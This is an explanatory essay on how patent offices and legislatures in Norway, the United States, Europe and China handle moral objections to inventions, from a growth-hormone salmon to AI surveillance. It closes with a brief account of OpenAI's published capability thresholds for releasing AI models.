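In 2008 the five regular members were a molecular biologist, two researchers from the Veterinary Institute, a hospital doctor and a sociologist. In their study they argued that good ethical advice requires knowledge of the subject, skill in ethical argument and moral judgement, and that a committee should ideally include lay people as well. The members differed from the examiners mainly in that they worked outside the patent system.

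### The AquaBounty salmon

The patent office sent the committee its first case on 25 August 2004 and called it a test case. The application, which had reached Norway in 1993, was for Atlantic salmon with an added growth hormone gene. At eight months, the altered fish had on average gained four times as much weight as ordinary salmon. The office asked the committee whether the fish suffered as a result of the genetic modification and whether any pollution damage had materialised.

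The answer to the first question could decide the case, because Norway had adopted the Directive's rule on suffering animals and the salmon offered no medical benefit to set against any suffering. Yet the application contained almost nothing about the animals' health. It did not explain why two of the eight modified fish had died, and it included no results for adult salmon, although the first modification dated from 1989.

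The committee therefore relied on published research, much of it about other species. Researchers had found deformed heads, jaws and gill covers in coho salmon with added growth hormone genes, and similar deformities in carp. Some of the modified salmon also swam badly. The committee cited one review that denied that fish feel pain and four papers that found strong signs that they do. It concluded that there was a "strong probability" that the modified salmon could suffer, and that the applicant had to show otherwise.

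On the second question, the committee conceded that no pollution damage had occurred. It then considered whether damage might follow, which the office had not asked. Farmed fish escape, and in some Norwegian rivers escaped farmed salmon made up as much as 30% of the fish. The modified salmon were not sterile, so they could breed with wild salmon. Nobody had done the research needed to tell whether the new gene would then die out or spread and leave the wild stock more vulnerable to disease.

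The committee applied the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act on a plausible threat of serious harm without waiting for proof. It reasoned that by the time anyone was certain, it would be too late to repair the damage. It also considered that fish farmers, and perhaps consumers, would benefit, while the harm would fall on the fish and the environment. A lay panel in a European research project had viewed a fast-growing salmon more favourably, but that salmon was hypothetical and sterile, and the panel considered its sterility decisive. On 10 December 2004 the committee unanimously advised the office to refuse the patent.

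The applicant responded with a declaration by Kurt Gamperl of Memorial University of Newfoundland, a report on nutrients and hormones in the fish, and a film. In April 2005 the office asked the committee whether this new material changed its mind, and the committee kept to its advice. It found that the film had no commentary and offered no basis for comparison. The report might have been relevant to whether the fish was safe to eat, but not to its welfare. The declaration was unpublished and repeated what the applicant had already asserted. None of the material dealt with the environment, which the committee regarded as a sufficient reason for refusal by itself.

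The office granted the patent anyway, with a narrower claim. The committee later complained that nobody had told it about the office's further reasoning.

The office and the committee disagreed less about morality than about evidence. The office had asked about suffering and pollution, so it evidently accepted that they could matter. But its guidelines require proof, Hanssen explains, and findings about other modified fish did not count because they concerned a different invention. He points out that outsiders can rarely meet this requirement, because the data about an invention usually belong to the applicant, who has no interest in revealing harm. The committee wanted the applicant to produce independent, peer-reviewed research instead. Greenpeace and the EPO had disagreed about herbicide-resistant crops in much the same way.

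The office could rely on the EPO's decision in that case for the environmental question, since it required more than possible hazards. The committee had the better argument on suffering. The Norwegian Act uses the word "can", and deformities in closely related fish are reasonable evidence that a modification can cause suffering, though the committee admitted that effects may differ even between close relatives. The contrary evidence about this particular salmon was mainly one scientist's unpublished declaration. Under the standard of the 2004 oncomouse appeal, the salmon patent should have failed if any suffering was likely.

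### A committee without a portfolio

The salmon was still the committee's only case when it published its 2008 study, whose title means "Patent committee without a portfolio". By then the Norwegian office was receiving about 600 biotechnology applications a year. In 2007 a member of parliament told the chamber that the committee had handled two cases, and the committee corrected him in a footnote.

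In the study, the committee's members worried that they served as an "indulgence", in the religious sense, easing consciences without affecting any patents. The patent office, however, had written in 2007 that the committee was working very satisfactorily. It also explained that it needed advice only when it was in doubt, not when an application clearly had to be refused or narrowed.

In 2011 the ethics committee told the Ministry of Justice that it had still received only one case from the patent office (Patentnemnda, 2011). The courts had been able to consult it since 2008 but had sent it no cases. The committee described its own function as symbolic, much as Drahos (1999) had dismissed expert commissions on biotechnology as "symbolic regulation". Hanssen (2019) still counted only one referral.

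The obvious remedy was to let the committee take up cases itself. The majority on parliament's business committee asked the government in 2007 to consider this, for applications to the Norwegian office and for European applications meant to cover Norway. More than four years later, the Ministry of Justice was still preparing a consultation paper. The ethics committee suggested two ways of doing it:

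- The office would have to refer every application that was very likely to raise ethical questions, even if it had no doubt about the answer.
- The committee would go through all patent applications itself and choose the ones to examine.

It preferred the first, because the second would need more money and expertise than its secretariat had. But under the first model, the patent office would still decide which applications raised ethical questions. The reform does not seem to have happened. The regulations in force in 2015 still provided only for requests from the office, and in 2019 Hanssen described the committee's task as helping the office in doubtful cases.

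### Why the cases did not come

Perhaps Norway had few hard cases. The country joined the EPO in 2008, and the government expected that most patents for Norway would then be granted by the EPO without going before the committee. The Norwegian office can review these patents only if somebody challenges them, and must then consult the committee if it is in doubt. The courts' silence also suggests that there were few hard cases, since judges have no reason to protect the patent office from advice.

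However, EPO membership cannot explain why the patent office referred only one application to the committee in the first four years. At 600 a year, the office would have received about 2,400 biotechnology applications in that time. The one it referred had already been at the office for years. The committee tried several times to find out how many of the others were doubtful but got no figure, so nobody outside the office can tell.

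The rule for referral explains more. The office had to consult the committee only if it was in doubt, and its guidelines, like the EPO's, reserved the exclusion for rare and extreme cases. Examiners who may refuse only what is plainly unacceptable should grant arguable cases, so they will seldom feel in doubt. The committee argued that legislators who set up a body for doubtful cases cannot have meant the exclusion to cover only inventions for which a patent would be unthinkable. That is a sensible reading of the Act, but the committee could not impose it on the office.

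The office also had little reason to look for doubt. A referral could add months to an application, and after the salmon case the office might expect advice it did not want to follow. There is no evidence that it deliberately held cases back, but because it controlled access to the committee, cases could go unreferred without any deliberate effort. A company that gives its release board outside advisers also has to decide who may consult them.

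The committee put much of the blame on unclear criteria and proposed a checklist. Examiners would look for harm to the welfare of people or animals, offences against dignity, serious damage to nature or social relations, and doubtful claims to ownership. Doubt on any one point would be enough for a referral. The checklist is clear but very broad. The ownership item would cover patents on human genes, although the Patents Act expressly allows patents on genes that scientists have isolated from the body. The office could have resisted the list on legal grounds, so clearer criteria alone would not have ended the disagreement.

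An EPO official told the committee in 2007 that EPO examiners must use an internal checklist to mark whether each application raises a potential ethical problem. The committee wanted the Norwegian office to do the same with a published list. Examiners would then at least have had to consider the question each time, and the committee could have asked how often they flagged a problem.

### Ethicists in the office, or advice on the rules

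In *On value-laden patents*, Acosta (2024) argues for bringing bioethicists into patent offices. The usual objections are that the offices are not staffed or equipped to judge ethics and that a patent does not give permission to use an invention. Acosta replies that patent owners do not normally need permission to use their inventions, and that a patent's claims already point to particular uses, so an examiner has something to judge. This reply is persuasive for inventions in general but weaker for new drugs and genetically modified crops, which normally need a regulator's approval and are the subject of many of the moral disputes.

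Acosta also interviewed Spanish patent examiners, two of whom described being morally troubled by an invention for derailing trains. The applicant said it would protect stations from trains that were out of control or used in a terrorist attack, because a derailment would do less damage than a crash into the station. The examiners felt they had no choice but to grant the patent.

Acosta takes the case as proof that Europe reads the exclusion too narrowly. But the examiners had noticed the moral problem without help. They had no legal ground to refuse the patent because the device also has an acceptable use, and a bioethicist could not have given them one.

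An ethicist on the patent office's staff would still have one advantage over the Norwegian committee, because they could see applications that nobody had thought to refer to it. But they would be less independent. If Drahos is right that patent offices' attitudes come from their fees and their competition for investment, a staff ethicist would work under the same pressures.

Denmark's Council of Ethics (Det Etiske Råd) has advised on patent rules rather than on individual applications. Its statement *Bioteknologi, patenter og etik*, completed in September 2025 on the council's own initiative, deals partly with the European ban on patents for editing the human germ line. Ten members wanted to keep the ban, and six wanted to lift it for medical treatments.

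No member thought every future use of germline editing would be wrong. Some of the ten doubted that anyone could draw a clear line in practice between acceptable and unacceptable uses. Others feared that patents would be a first step towards approval. Some of the six answered that a patent does not give permission to use an invention, and that a total ban makes sense only if every conceivable use is plainly unacceptable or highly controversial. The members also acknowledged the argument that a technical and legal system like patent law is not suited to ethical judgements and should not be used to make them.

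The council chose its own subject, a freedom the Norwegian committee had asked for. Its working group spent nearly eleven months on the subject, compared with the three months Norwegian law allows, but the council still did not agree. A patent office that consulted such a body about a single application might get good reasons on both sides and would then have to decide for itself. Such disagreement matters less when the question is what the law should be, because elected politicians can read both sets of reasons and answer to voters for their choice.

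## The United States: a patent office that stopped judging morality

The United States leaves moral limits on patents almost entirely to elected politicians. Its patent law has no general morality exclusion, and its judges now hold that the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) cannot refuse an invention as immoral unless Congress has said so. But for more than 150 years, American judges applied a moral test, which they based on the legal requirement that an invention be "useful".

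### From pumps to slot machines

The morality test began in a dispute about pumps, *Lowell v. Lewis*, which the Massachusetts Circuit Court decided in 1817. The owner of a pump patent sued a rival, who replied that a patented pump had to be better than the common kind. Justice Joseph Story told the jury that an invention only had to avoid being "frivolous or injurious to the well-being, good policy, or sound morals of society". He read "useful" as the opposite of "mischievous or immoral", and his examples of inventions that could not be patented were new ways to poison people, promote debauchery or assist assassination. No one had called the pump immoral, so his remark about morals did not affect the case.

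Later judges turned it into a rule, known as the moral utility doctrine. *Patent First, Ask Questions Later* (Bagley, 2003) lists cases in which courts used the doctrine against gambling machines, including a toy racecourse in 1889 and a coin-operated device in 1897. Courts also used it against deceptive products, such as a process for putting spots on tobacco leaves and seamless stockings made to look seamed.

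The doctrine weakened as attitudes changed and judges required less of inventors. In 1903 a federal appeals court asked only whether an invention could serve any beneficial end, and nearly all inventions can. In 1977 the USPTO's appeal board accepted a gambling machine. It held that an invention is useful if people can achieve a good result with it, even if they more often use it for a bad one. The EPO makes a similar allowance for inventions that people could abuse.

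The Supreme Court then made it harder to revive the doctrine. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), it allowed a patent on a bacterium engineered to break down oil. Opponents had warned that genetic research could spread disease and reduce the value placed on human life. The court replied that it was "without competence" to weigh such arguments and that the choice was a matter of "high policy" for Congress. It added that refusing patents might slow the research but would not stop it.

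### The drink dispenser

Bagley regards a case about a cold-drink dispenser as the end of the doctrine. Some dispensers keep the finished drink in a clear bowl on the counter, where it attracts customers. Others mix syrup and water out of sight when somebody orders. Juicy Whip patented a dispenser of the second kind that looked like the first. Its display held a moving liquid that was not fit to drink, according to Quimbee's *Juicy Whip, Inc. v. Orange Bang, Inc*, a summary for law students.

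Juicy Whip sued a competitor, Orange Bang, for infringement, and a federal court in California declared the patent invalid because the invention was not useful. *Talk:Juicy Whip v. Orange Bang, 185 F.3d 1364 (1999)*, a university class page on Bill Goodwine's Wiki, reproduces much of the later appeal opinion, which sets out the lower court's reasons. The machine was meant to make customers believe that their drink came from the display bowl. Juicy Whip argued that the display accurately showed customers what they would get and spared shopkeepers from cleaning bowls, but the judge considered these benefits inseparable from the deception. He also held that making a product easier to sell does not by itself benefit the public.

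The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, reversed this decision on 6 August 1999. It held that making one product look like another is itself a benefit, and cited imitation diamonds, imitation leather and a patented imitation hamburger as examples. These comparisons are not very close, because people who buy imitation leather usually know what it is, while Juicy Whip's customers might think they were drinking from the bowl.

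The court also argued, independently of the comparisons, that the utility requirement does not make the USPTO or the courts "arbiters of deceptive trade practices". Congress had given that work to agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Food and Drug Administration. Congress could also bar patents on deceptive inventions, as it had done for inventions useful only in atomic weapons. The EPO's appeal board had also deferred to regulators in the herbicide-resistance case, but it had a written morality exclusion to apply, while the American judges had only the word "useful" to interpret.

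Strictly, the decision covers only inventions that fool people, and the court did not say that Story's examples, inventions for poisoning or assassination, had become patentable. Bagley thinks the doctrine has not survived, though she acknowledges that some commentators disagree. Her view is more convincing because the court's reasoning applies equally to other kinds of immorality. In 2001 the USPTO wrote that when an application meets the statute's requirements, "there is no basis to deny" it.

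### An application meant to fail

The USPTO had taken a different approach three years earlier. In December 1997 Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College, applied for a patent on creatures that were part human and part animal. He worked with Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had co-written a brief against the bacterium patent. In PBS's *Extended Interview*, Newman said Rifkin had challenged him to propose something feasible and useful that would shock most people. Newman proposed mixing cells from human embryos with those of another species, such as a chimpanzee, and letting the mixture develop, possibly to birth. Scientists had already combined sheep and goats in this way. Newman never intended to make such a creature, and US law did not require him to.

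The USPTO responded on 1 April 1998 with a media notice that quoted Story and said some human-animal mixtures could fail the "public policy and morality aspects of the utility requirement". *Gods and Monsters* (Dowie, 2004) reports that the commissioner, Bruce Lehman, told reporters the office would never approve the application or any other "immoral inventions". Lehman had in effect announced the result before the examination, which Dowie writes shocked legal scholars because the office must normally stay silent about an application until it has decided.

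The examiners eventually relied mainly on a different argument, that Newman's claims could cover a human being. The Washington Post (1998) reported that the office based its policy against patenting human beings on the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, but had never had to decide how human an animal must be to qualify for that protection. BioCentury's *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit* (1999) reported that the office rejected the claims in June 1999 partly because their broadest reading "embraces a human being". Newman recalled that the office also raised technical objections, including that the sheep-goat mixtures made his idea unoriginal and that his description was too vague.

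The final refusal came on 11 February 2005. John Doll, the deputy commissioner for patents, said he did not think anyone knew how to separate humans from nonhumans "in terms of crude percentages", according to Animal People's *Patent on hybrid human denied* (2005). Officials called the case fairly easy because the method could have produced something "much more person than not", according to a press report quoted in IPBiz's *Newman/Rifkin effort succeeds; patent application rejected* (2005). The press report warned that newer methods would let scientists adjust the proportions, making the patent office the "federal arbiter of what is human".

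Bagley had already questioned the constitutional argument, because a patent would not let its owner force the creature to do anything and so is not clearly a form of slavery. She also pointed out that under the Supreme Court's rulings at the time, an early embryo was not a person with constitutional rights. These are serious objections, but Newman had wanted the patent refused, so he had little reason to ask a court to consider them.

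He told PBS that if the patent had been granted, he would have refused to license it and done what he could to make the technology hard to commercialize. Other patent owners may prefer to allow an invention's use on ethical conditions. Ebrahim (2025), in *Bioethics of Patents and Licensing*, reports that the debate about bioethics and patents has shifted from morality exceptions towards such ethical licences.

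### How Congress came to exclude human organisms

While Newman's application was pending, the USPTO granted the University of Missouri a patent on methods of producing a "cloned mammal". The claims did not exclude humans, the same omission that had embarrassed the EPO over its Edinburgh patent. In June 2002 Senator Sam Brownback proposed a ban on patents covering human organisms or human cloning. Several senators called it unnecessary because the USPTO already refused to patent human beings, and the Senate did not adopt it.

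This was a strange reason to do nothing, because the senators were relying on a patent office policy, and the office had said the year before that it could only apply the statutes Congress passed. Leaving ethics to the legislature works badly if legislators think somebody else has already dealt with it.

In late 2003 Congress agreed on a one-year budget measure that stopped the USPTO from spending money on granting patents on human organisms. The America Invents Act of 2011 made the bar permanent for claims "directed to or encompassing a human organism". Potter Clarkson's *Comparing EPC Article 53(a) and US patent law in gene editing ethics* describes the bar as narrow and says it leaves most biotechnology, including gene-editing techniques, unaffected. The Act's wording leaves open Doll's question of how human an organism must be for the bar to apply.

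### The Sensitive Application Warning System

The USPTO continued to watch for controversial inventions after it lost the power to refuse immoral ones. In 1994 it had set up the Sensitive Application Warning System (SAWS), which let examiners warn their superiors that the office might issue a patent "on a sensitive matter", according to the USPTO's *Sensitive Application Warning System* (2015). The office said it applied the same legal standards to flagged applications as to all others, and that flagged applications usually made up about 0.04% of those pending.

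A leaked memo revealed the system in 2006, but it attracted little attention until the patent lawyer Kate Gaudry obtained internal documents in 2014 under the Freedom of Information Act. In Gaudry (2015), in *The Demise Of SAWS And The Power Of Public Attention*, she and a colleague reported about a hundred criteria for flagging an application. With examples from two other accounts of the documents, Chung (2015), in *U.S. ends program flagging 'sensitive' patent requests*, and IP Spotlight's *USPTO retires SAWS* (2015), they fall into several groups:

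- **Ethically sensitive subjects:** abortion devices, a suicide machine, medical tests based on race, and "objectionable content".
- **Claims that seemed too good to be true:** perpetual motion machines, and cures for diseases that had been considered incurable.
- **Possible embarrassment:** "seemingly frivolous or silly subject matter", and anything likely to bring "unwanted media coverage".
- **Broad commercial fields:** smartphones, online commerce and inventions of "pioneering scope".

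If an examiner wanted to allow a flagged application, up to seven more officials reviewed it first. The USPTO did not tell applicants about the flag. Gaudry found that flagged applications were much less likely to become patents, and that those that did took nearly twice as long as the average patent. These figures do not prove that the extra review caused the refusals, since the flagged applications included perpetual motion machines, many of which the office should expect to refuse anyway. The secrecy is easier to criticise, because applicants could not answer an objection they did not know about, and outsiders could not check whether officials were applying the ordinary standards.

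The office told reporters in December 2014 that the system was not secret. It closed SAWS on 2 March 2015, saying that staff had made little use of it and that it brought "minimal benefit". It added that outsiders could comment on most applications because it now published them after eighteen months, but it had been publishing them that way since 2001. Gaudry attributes the closure to press coverage and notes that the office closed SAWS one day before answering another of her requests. The timing makes her explanation the more likely one, though the official reasons may also be true.

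Two inventors later sued over SAWS. In its 2019 reply, the USPTO argued that delay and additional checks were not "adverse determinations". It also confirmed that an application could count as sensitive if its subject was politically or ethically controversial (IPWatchdog, *USPTO Seeks Dismissal of Class Action Inventor Suit Filed Over SAWS Program*, 2019). SAWS therefore covered ethical subjects, but its criteria treated them much like silly inventions, as possible sources of bad publicity. A release board could make the same mistake if it judged a model by the bad publicity it might cause instead of the harm it might do.

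### Should patent offices leave ethics to the legislature?

Supporters of the American approach can argue first that Congress has democratic authority. Its members answer to voters and can hold hearings. Congress also has remedies that a patent office lacks. An examiner can narrow or refuse a claim but cannot exempt a profession from it. In 1993 an eye surgeon, Samuel Pallin, sued another doctor for using his patented method of cataract surgery, and the American Medical Association condemned such patents as unethical. Congress responded in 1996 with a compromise that still lets inventors patent medical procedures but stops them from enforcing new patents against doctors.

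The history of the moral utility doctrine also supports the argument from consistency. Judges refused patents on gambling machines in 1889 and the USPTO's board accepted one in 1977, although the statute still used the same word, "useful". An inventor could not have predicted from the statute when gambling would become acceptable. On competence, agencies that regulate drugs or advertising know more than the patent office about the harms in their fields.

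Bagley accepts that Congress should decide, but objects that the USPTO grants the patent first and Congress debates it later, if at all. In the meantime, the limits depend on what scientists and their lawyers choose to put in their applications. She says that scientists hold no public hearings and have no special ability to decide, for instance, when human life begins, though she does not accuse them of bad faith. She also regards a patent as indirect funding, because it attracts investors. The government was thus encouraging research on human cloning that it refused to pay for directly.

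Bagley argues that waiting until a patent exists makes the decision harder. By then the owner has money at stake and a reason to lobby, and may have a constitutional claim to compensation if the patent is cancelled. When the USPTO patented Harvard's cancer-prone mouse in April 1988, Congress was already considering a moratorium on animal patents. The bills failed, and Bagley thinks they were harder to pass because a real invention with medical promise already existed.

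Her argument about timing is strong, but her argument about incentives is less convincing. She writes that much controversial research would probably stop without patents, but she doesn't measure the effect, and the Supreme Court in *Chakrabarty* expected research to continue. Her claim that Congress had never really made a choice was fair in 2003, after the confusion over Brownback's proposal, but it is weaker now that Congress has excluded human organisms from patenting and gone no further.

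Bagley suggests that Congress could pass a general morality clause or a list of exclusions, or set up a procedure for reviewing controversial applications before a patent is granted. In one version, the USPTO would report such applications to an ethics committee, and each could proceed unless the committee objected within a fixed time. The deadline would limit delay, but the USPTO would still choose which applications to report. Under a similar arrangement in Norway, the committee received only one case.

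## Patent offices judging AI inventions: Europe and China

Patent offices also judge inventions that use AI, such as cameras that pick out a face in a crowd. Europe's four listed exclusions all concern biotechnology, so the EPO can refuse an AI invention on moral grounds only under the general exclusion in Article 53(a). The EPO's rule on abuse makes such a refusal unlikely. Since January 2026, China's patent office has told its examiners to check AI inventions specifically for unlawful or immoral content.

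### A drug for putting animals down

In its Guidelines, the European Patent Office traces the rule on abuse to a 2005 Boards of Appeal decision about a veterinary drug, *T 0866/01*. Michigan State University had patented a solution that vets inject to euthanise animals. The solution combined a lethal dose of an anaesthetic with chloroquine or quinacrine, malaria drugs that poison the heart in large amounts. With an existing product, the heart could keep beating visibly for many minutes, which was unpleasant for owners to watch.

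The opponents included a group of sixteen people, several of them doctors, and Hubert Hüppe, a member of the German parliament. They objected that the same mixture would kill humans. The group argued that the mere possibility of such misuse should be enough reason to refuse a patent, and Hüppe relied on the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

The university replied that almost any chemical can kill in a high enough dose, and that the EPO normally grants patents on chemicals without limiting the dose or purpose. It also cited an example from the Enlarged Board of Appeal, a copying machine so precise that someone could adapt it to forge the security strips in banknotes. The Enlarged Board saw no reason to exclude the machine, because its precision had many acceptable uses.

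The opposition division had agreed with the opponents that the original claims covered killing people, and it kept the patent in force only after the university changed "mammal" to "lower mammal". But the university made this change only in the description and in three claims about dosage. The main claim, to the mixture itself, stayed the same, so it covered every use, as the opponents pointed out on appeal. The board still upheld the patent in May 2005, noting that many vets consider such drugs indispensable for relieving animals' suffering.

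The patent survived because the drug had an acceptable use, not because of the new wording, which had changed little. The rule does not require examiners to ask how common that use is. An invention can pass even if most buyers would abuse it, and a general-purpose AI model would pass easily.

### Why most surveillance patents pass

Wernick (2024), in *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents*, applies the rule to systems that identify, track or sort people, for example by their faces or apparent emotions. Companies often develop these systems to improve security, so she thinks the EPO is unlikely to consider them a threat to public order, even if a government could use them to oppress dissidents. She concludes that the exclusion does not apply to most surveillance patents, because most of these systems also have lawful uses.

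Wernick makes an exception for blatant cases, such as a system designed to single out an ethnic group for policing. The exception doesn't cover a system just because it can detect ethnicity, since it may need that ability to work accurately. She mentions several Chinese patents on facial recognition that explicitly made it possible to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. After the patents attracted publicity, the companies amended one and withdrew two. Her distinction depends heavily on what applicants write, so a company that described the same software as a general tool for classifying faces would probably avoid the objection.

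Two other scholars want a stricter exclusion. Grosse Ruse-Khan would ask whether an invention's predominant use is "helpful and not harmful". Pila would have the patent office assess the risks of emerging technologies on a precautionary basis, with help from government, industry and others. Wernick thinks patent offices are the wrong bodies for this work, for several reasons:

- A surveillance platform combines many inventions, and an examiner sees one at a time.
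- Some of its parts, such as cameras and sensors, are ordinary products, while others, such as mathematical methods, are not patentable at all.
- The harm depends on where and how people use the system, and may appear long after the grant.
- An interference with privacy or another right may be justified in one setting and not in another.

These are strong reasons not to ask examiners to forecast all of a technology's effects on human rights. They are weaker objections to Grosse Ruse-Khan's test, because an examiner can often tell from the application what an invention is mainly for.

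### Does publication make up for the patent?

Wernick also argues that patents open a secretive industry to scrutiny. She cites researchers who used software to find the main themes in the patents of Palantir, a data analysis company, and learned how its surveillance platform works. Others found that many Chinese patents on "smart cities" were about policing. She argues that if patent offices refused such inventions, companies would keep more of them as trade secrets.

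If the EPO refuses an application after publishing it, the public keeps the information and the company gets no exclusive right. So refusals would reduce disclosure only if companies came to expect them and stopped applying. A broad exclusion might have that effect, but one limited to blatant cases would give most companies no reason to stop applying. Wernick offers no evidence on how companies choose between patents and secrecy, and she acknowledges that the industry already relies on trade secrets.

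Refusing the patent would deny the company the profit and legitimacy that Thambisetty associates with one. But it would leave competitors free to use the published method, which is a poor result if the method is a tool of repression. A patent owner can choose its licensees. Wernick recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the atomic bomb to prevent others from using it, but few surveillance companies are likely to seek patents for that reason.

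The Uyghur patents support Wernick's point about scrutiny, since critics found the evidence in published documents. But a company that withdraws a patent application does not have to give up the technology, and Wernick does not report that any company did. Publication is a good reason not to exclude surveillance technology as a whole from patenting, but it only weakly justifies granting patents in the blatant cases, which she would let the EPO refuse anyway.

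Wernick's most practical suggestion adapts a proposal by another scholar, Spranger. Patent offices would alert a human rights agency when they had moral doubts about an invention but granted the patent because it also had harmless uses. For surveillance technology, Wernick would have them alert the authorities that enforce the European Union's AI Act, perhaps even before the application is published. Examiners would only have to notice a possible problem, and a body with power over the technology's use would decide what to do.

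### China's check on AI inventions

Article 5 of China's Patent Law denies patents to inventions that violate the law or social morality, or that harm the public interest. The China National Intellectual Property Administration applied this article specifically to AI in *国家知识产权局关于修改《专利审查指南》的决定* (2025), which added section 6.1.1 to the agency's examination guidelines. The section covers inventions that involve algorithms or business methods. Examiners must refuse a patent if such an invention collects data, manages labels, sets rules or makes recommendations in a way that is unlawful, immoral or harmful to the public interest.

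The order took effect on 1 January 2026. It also applies to applications already pending on that date, according to the Beijing patent attorneys 崔 and 党 (2026) in *中国『専利審査指南』の改正要点の解説*.

Article 5 already covered every field, so the new section added no ground for refusal. It specifies which parts of an AI invention examiners should check, and two worked examples show how. CNIPA gives no application numbers for these examples, and they do not show how often examiners refuse real AI inventions.

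### The mattress shop

The first example is a system for selling mattresses in a shopping centre. Cameras in the display stands photograph customers, and facial recognition software identifies them. The system then works out which mattress each customer really prefers, so the shop can target its marketing.

CNIPA treats this as a breach of China's Personal Information Protection Law. Under that law, people may install cameras or identification equipment in a public place only if public safety requires it, and they must put up prominent signs. They may use the images and identities only for public safety, unless the person recorded separately consents to another use. CNIPA reasons that selling mattresses is not necessary for public safety, that the system clearly collects the data without customers noticing, and that the application does not show that the collection is lawful.

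The applicant's claim does not mention secrecy or consent. CNIPA inferred the secrecy from the system's purpose, which was to discover customers' true preferences. An applicant could respond by adding signs and a step in which each customer consents, but that might not be enough. As CNIPA summarises the law, consent allows the data to be used for other purposes, but the equipment itself must still be necessary for public safety. It would be safer to remove the facial recognition and estimate preferences from anonymous data, such as how long people lie on each mattress, if the original application described how to do this.

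Kilpatrick's *China's Revised Patent Examination Guidelines for AI*, a law firm's note for American drafters, recommends the easier step of adding a statement about privacy and fairness compliance to every AI-related application. This might satisfy an examiner who objects that the application does not show lawful data collection, but it would not require any shop to ask its customers for consent.

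### The driverless car

The second example is a method of building a model that chooses a driverless car's path when the car cannot avoid a collision. The developers train the model on past emergencies. Its inputs are the car's speed, the distance and movement of obstacles in the car's own lane and the next, and the age and sex of pedestrians. For each past emergency, the developers also give it the path the vehicle took.

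This time CNIPA objects on moral grounds. It reasons that human lives have equal value and dignity, so using age and sex to choose whom to protect and whom to hit contradicts the public's "concept that all lives are equal", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025). CNIPA adds that the method would reinforce prejudice, damage trust in technology and make people worry about road safety.

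CNIPA cites no survey or other evidence for this view of public morality, although some people may well think that a car should spare a child. It has been more careful about inventions that break the law. *《专利审查指南》（2023）修改解读（三）* (2024), its commentary on an earlier revision, explains that CNIPA dropped equipment for forging cultural relics from its examples of unlawful inventions because no law expressly bans copying relics.

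Neither AI example covers amendments, but CNIPA's full guidelines, *专利审查指南* (2023), include a general rule for inventions that are only partly objectionable. The examiner must ask the applicant to delete the offending part, and may refuse the patent only if the applicant will not. The guidelines' example is a coin-operated pinball machine that pays out money for a high score. Removing the payout would leave an ordinary game, which is not objectionable.

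By the same reasoning, deleting age and sex would remove the moral objection to the driverless-car claim. The remaining data on speed, distance and movement are enough to choose a path, although the invention might no longer be new. An applicant could also try to keep age for a different purpose, such as predicting that a child may run into the road, but would need to rewrite the example claim because it uses age directly to choose the path.

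But deleting the words might not make the model fair, because it would still learn from the paths that vehicles took in the past. If those vehicles had tended to spare younger people, the model could learn to do the same by using walking speed as a proxy for age, since elderly people often walk more slowly. An examiner could not discover this by reading the claim, so somebody would have to test the trained model.

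### An acceptable use or a built-in wrong

The Chinese guidelines also allow for abuse by users. CNIPA accepts patents on medical poisons and narcotics, and on playing cards, although people abuse all of them. The two offices therefore agree that a later user's misconduct should not count against the inventor. But EPO examiners ask whether anyone could use the invention acceptably, while Chinese examiners ask whether the claimed method itself involves wrongdoing.

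The European exclusion would probably not apply to the mattress system. A shop could use it with customers' consent, and a breach of data protection law is not enough by itself to exclude an invention under Article 53(a). The driverless car is a harder case because, if its model always takes age and sex into account when deciding whom to hit, it is difficult to name an acceptable use. That makes it more like the landmine. Even so, the EPO would refuse a patent only if the public would clearly find the invention abhorrent.

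China has a counterpart to the European proviso. An invention is not unlawful merely because the law prohibits people from carrying it out, which is why weapons are patentable there. The mattress example is hard to reconcile with this rule, since the privacy law restricts how a shop may use cameras and data. CNIPA might answer that the mattress system works by collecting data unlawfully, whereas an army can use a weapon lawfully. On that reasoning, its examiners would also be asking whether the invention has an acceptable use.

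Examiners are better placed to look for a wrong built into the invention, because they can find it in the application without predicting anyone's behaviour. The EPO does something similar with its list of excluded inventions, which it used to refuse the human-pig chimeras, but it has no such list for AI. However, applicants write the applications, so one who claimed "characteristics of pedestrians" instead of age and sex might avoid the objection. Chinese examiners may consult the rest of the application where necessary, but a careful applicant could leave the details out there too.

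The Chinese check may also do little about state surveillance. The privacy law that ruled out the mattress shop's system allows identification equipment in public places if it is necessary for public safety, so a police system could comply with it. CNIPA's reasoning about equal lives might count against a system that sorts people by ethnicity, but neither example involves such a system.

Patent offices can reject some questionable AI inventions without making a moral judgement. Wernick would deal with poorly founded technology, such as emotion recognition, under the ordinary requirement that an invention must not be obvious. CNIPA's 2025 order gives a similar example, a method of predicting cancer from blood tests and a photograph of the face. CNIPA rejects the application as insufficiently explained because the applicant supplied no data showing that the method worked, and the link between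 faces and cancer is uncertain except for a few cancers, such as those of the facial skin. Technical examiners are well qualified to raise this objection, but it doesn't apply to a surveillance system that works as described.

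## How AI companies decide on release: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

A patent examiner judging an AI invention has only an application to read, while a company that has trained a model can test it before outsiders use it. Several companies have published rules for acting on the results of such tests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the Responsible Scaling Policy. The companies wrote these rules and can change them. AI developers must also obey the law, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separately covers some of those legal duties.

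### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
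| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Develops ways to exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Improving AI itself | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

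A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's guidelines call for it to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level.

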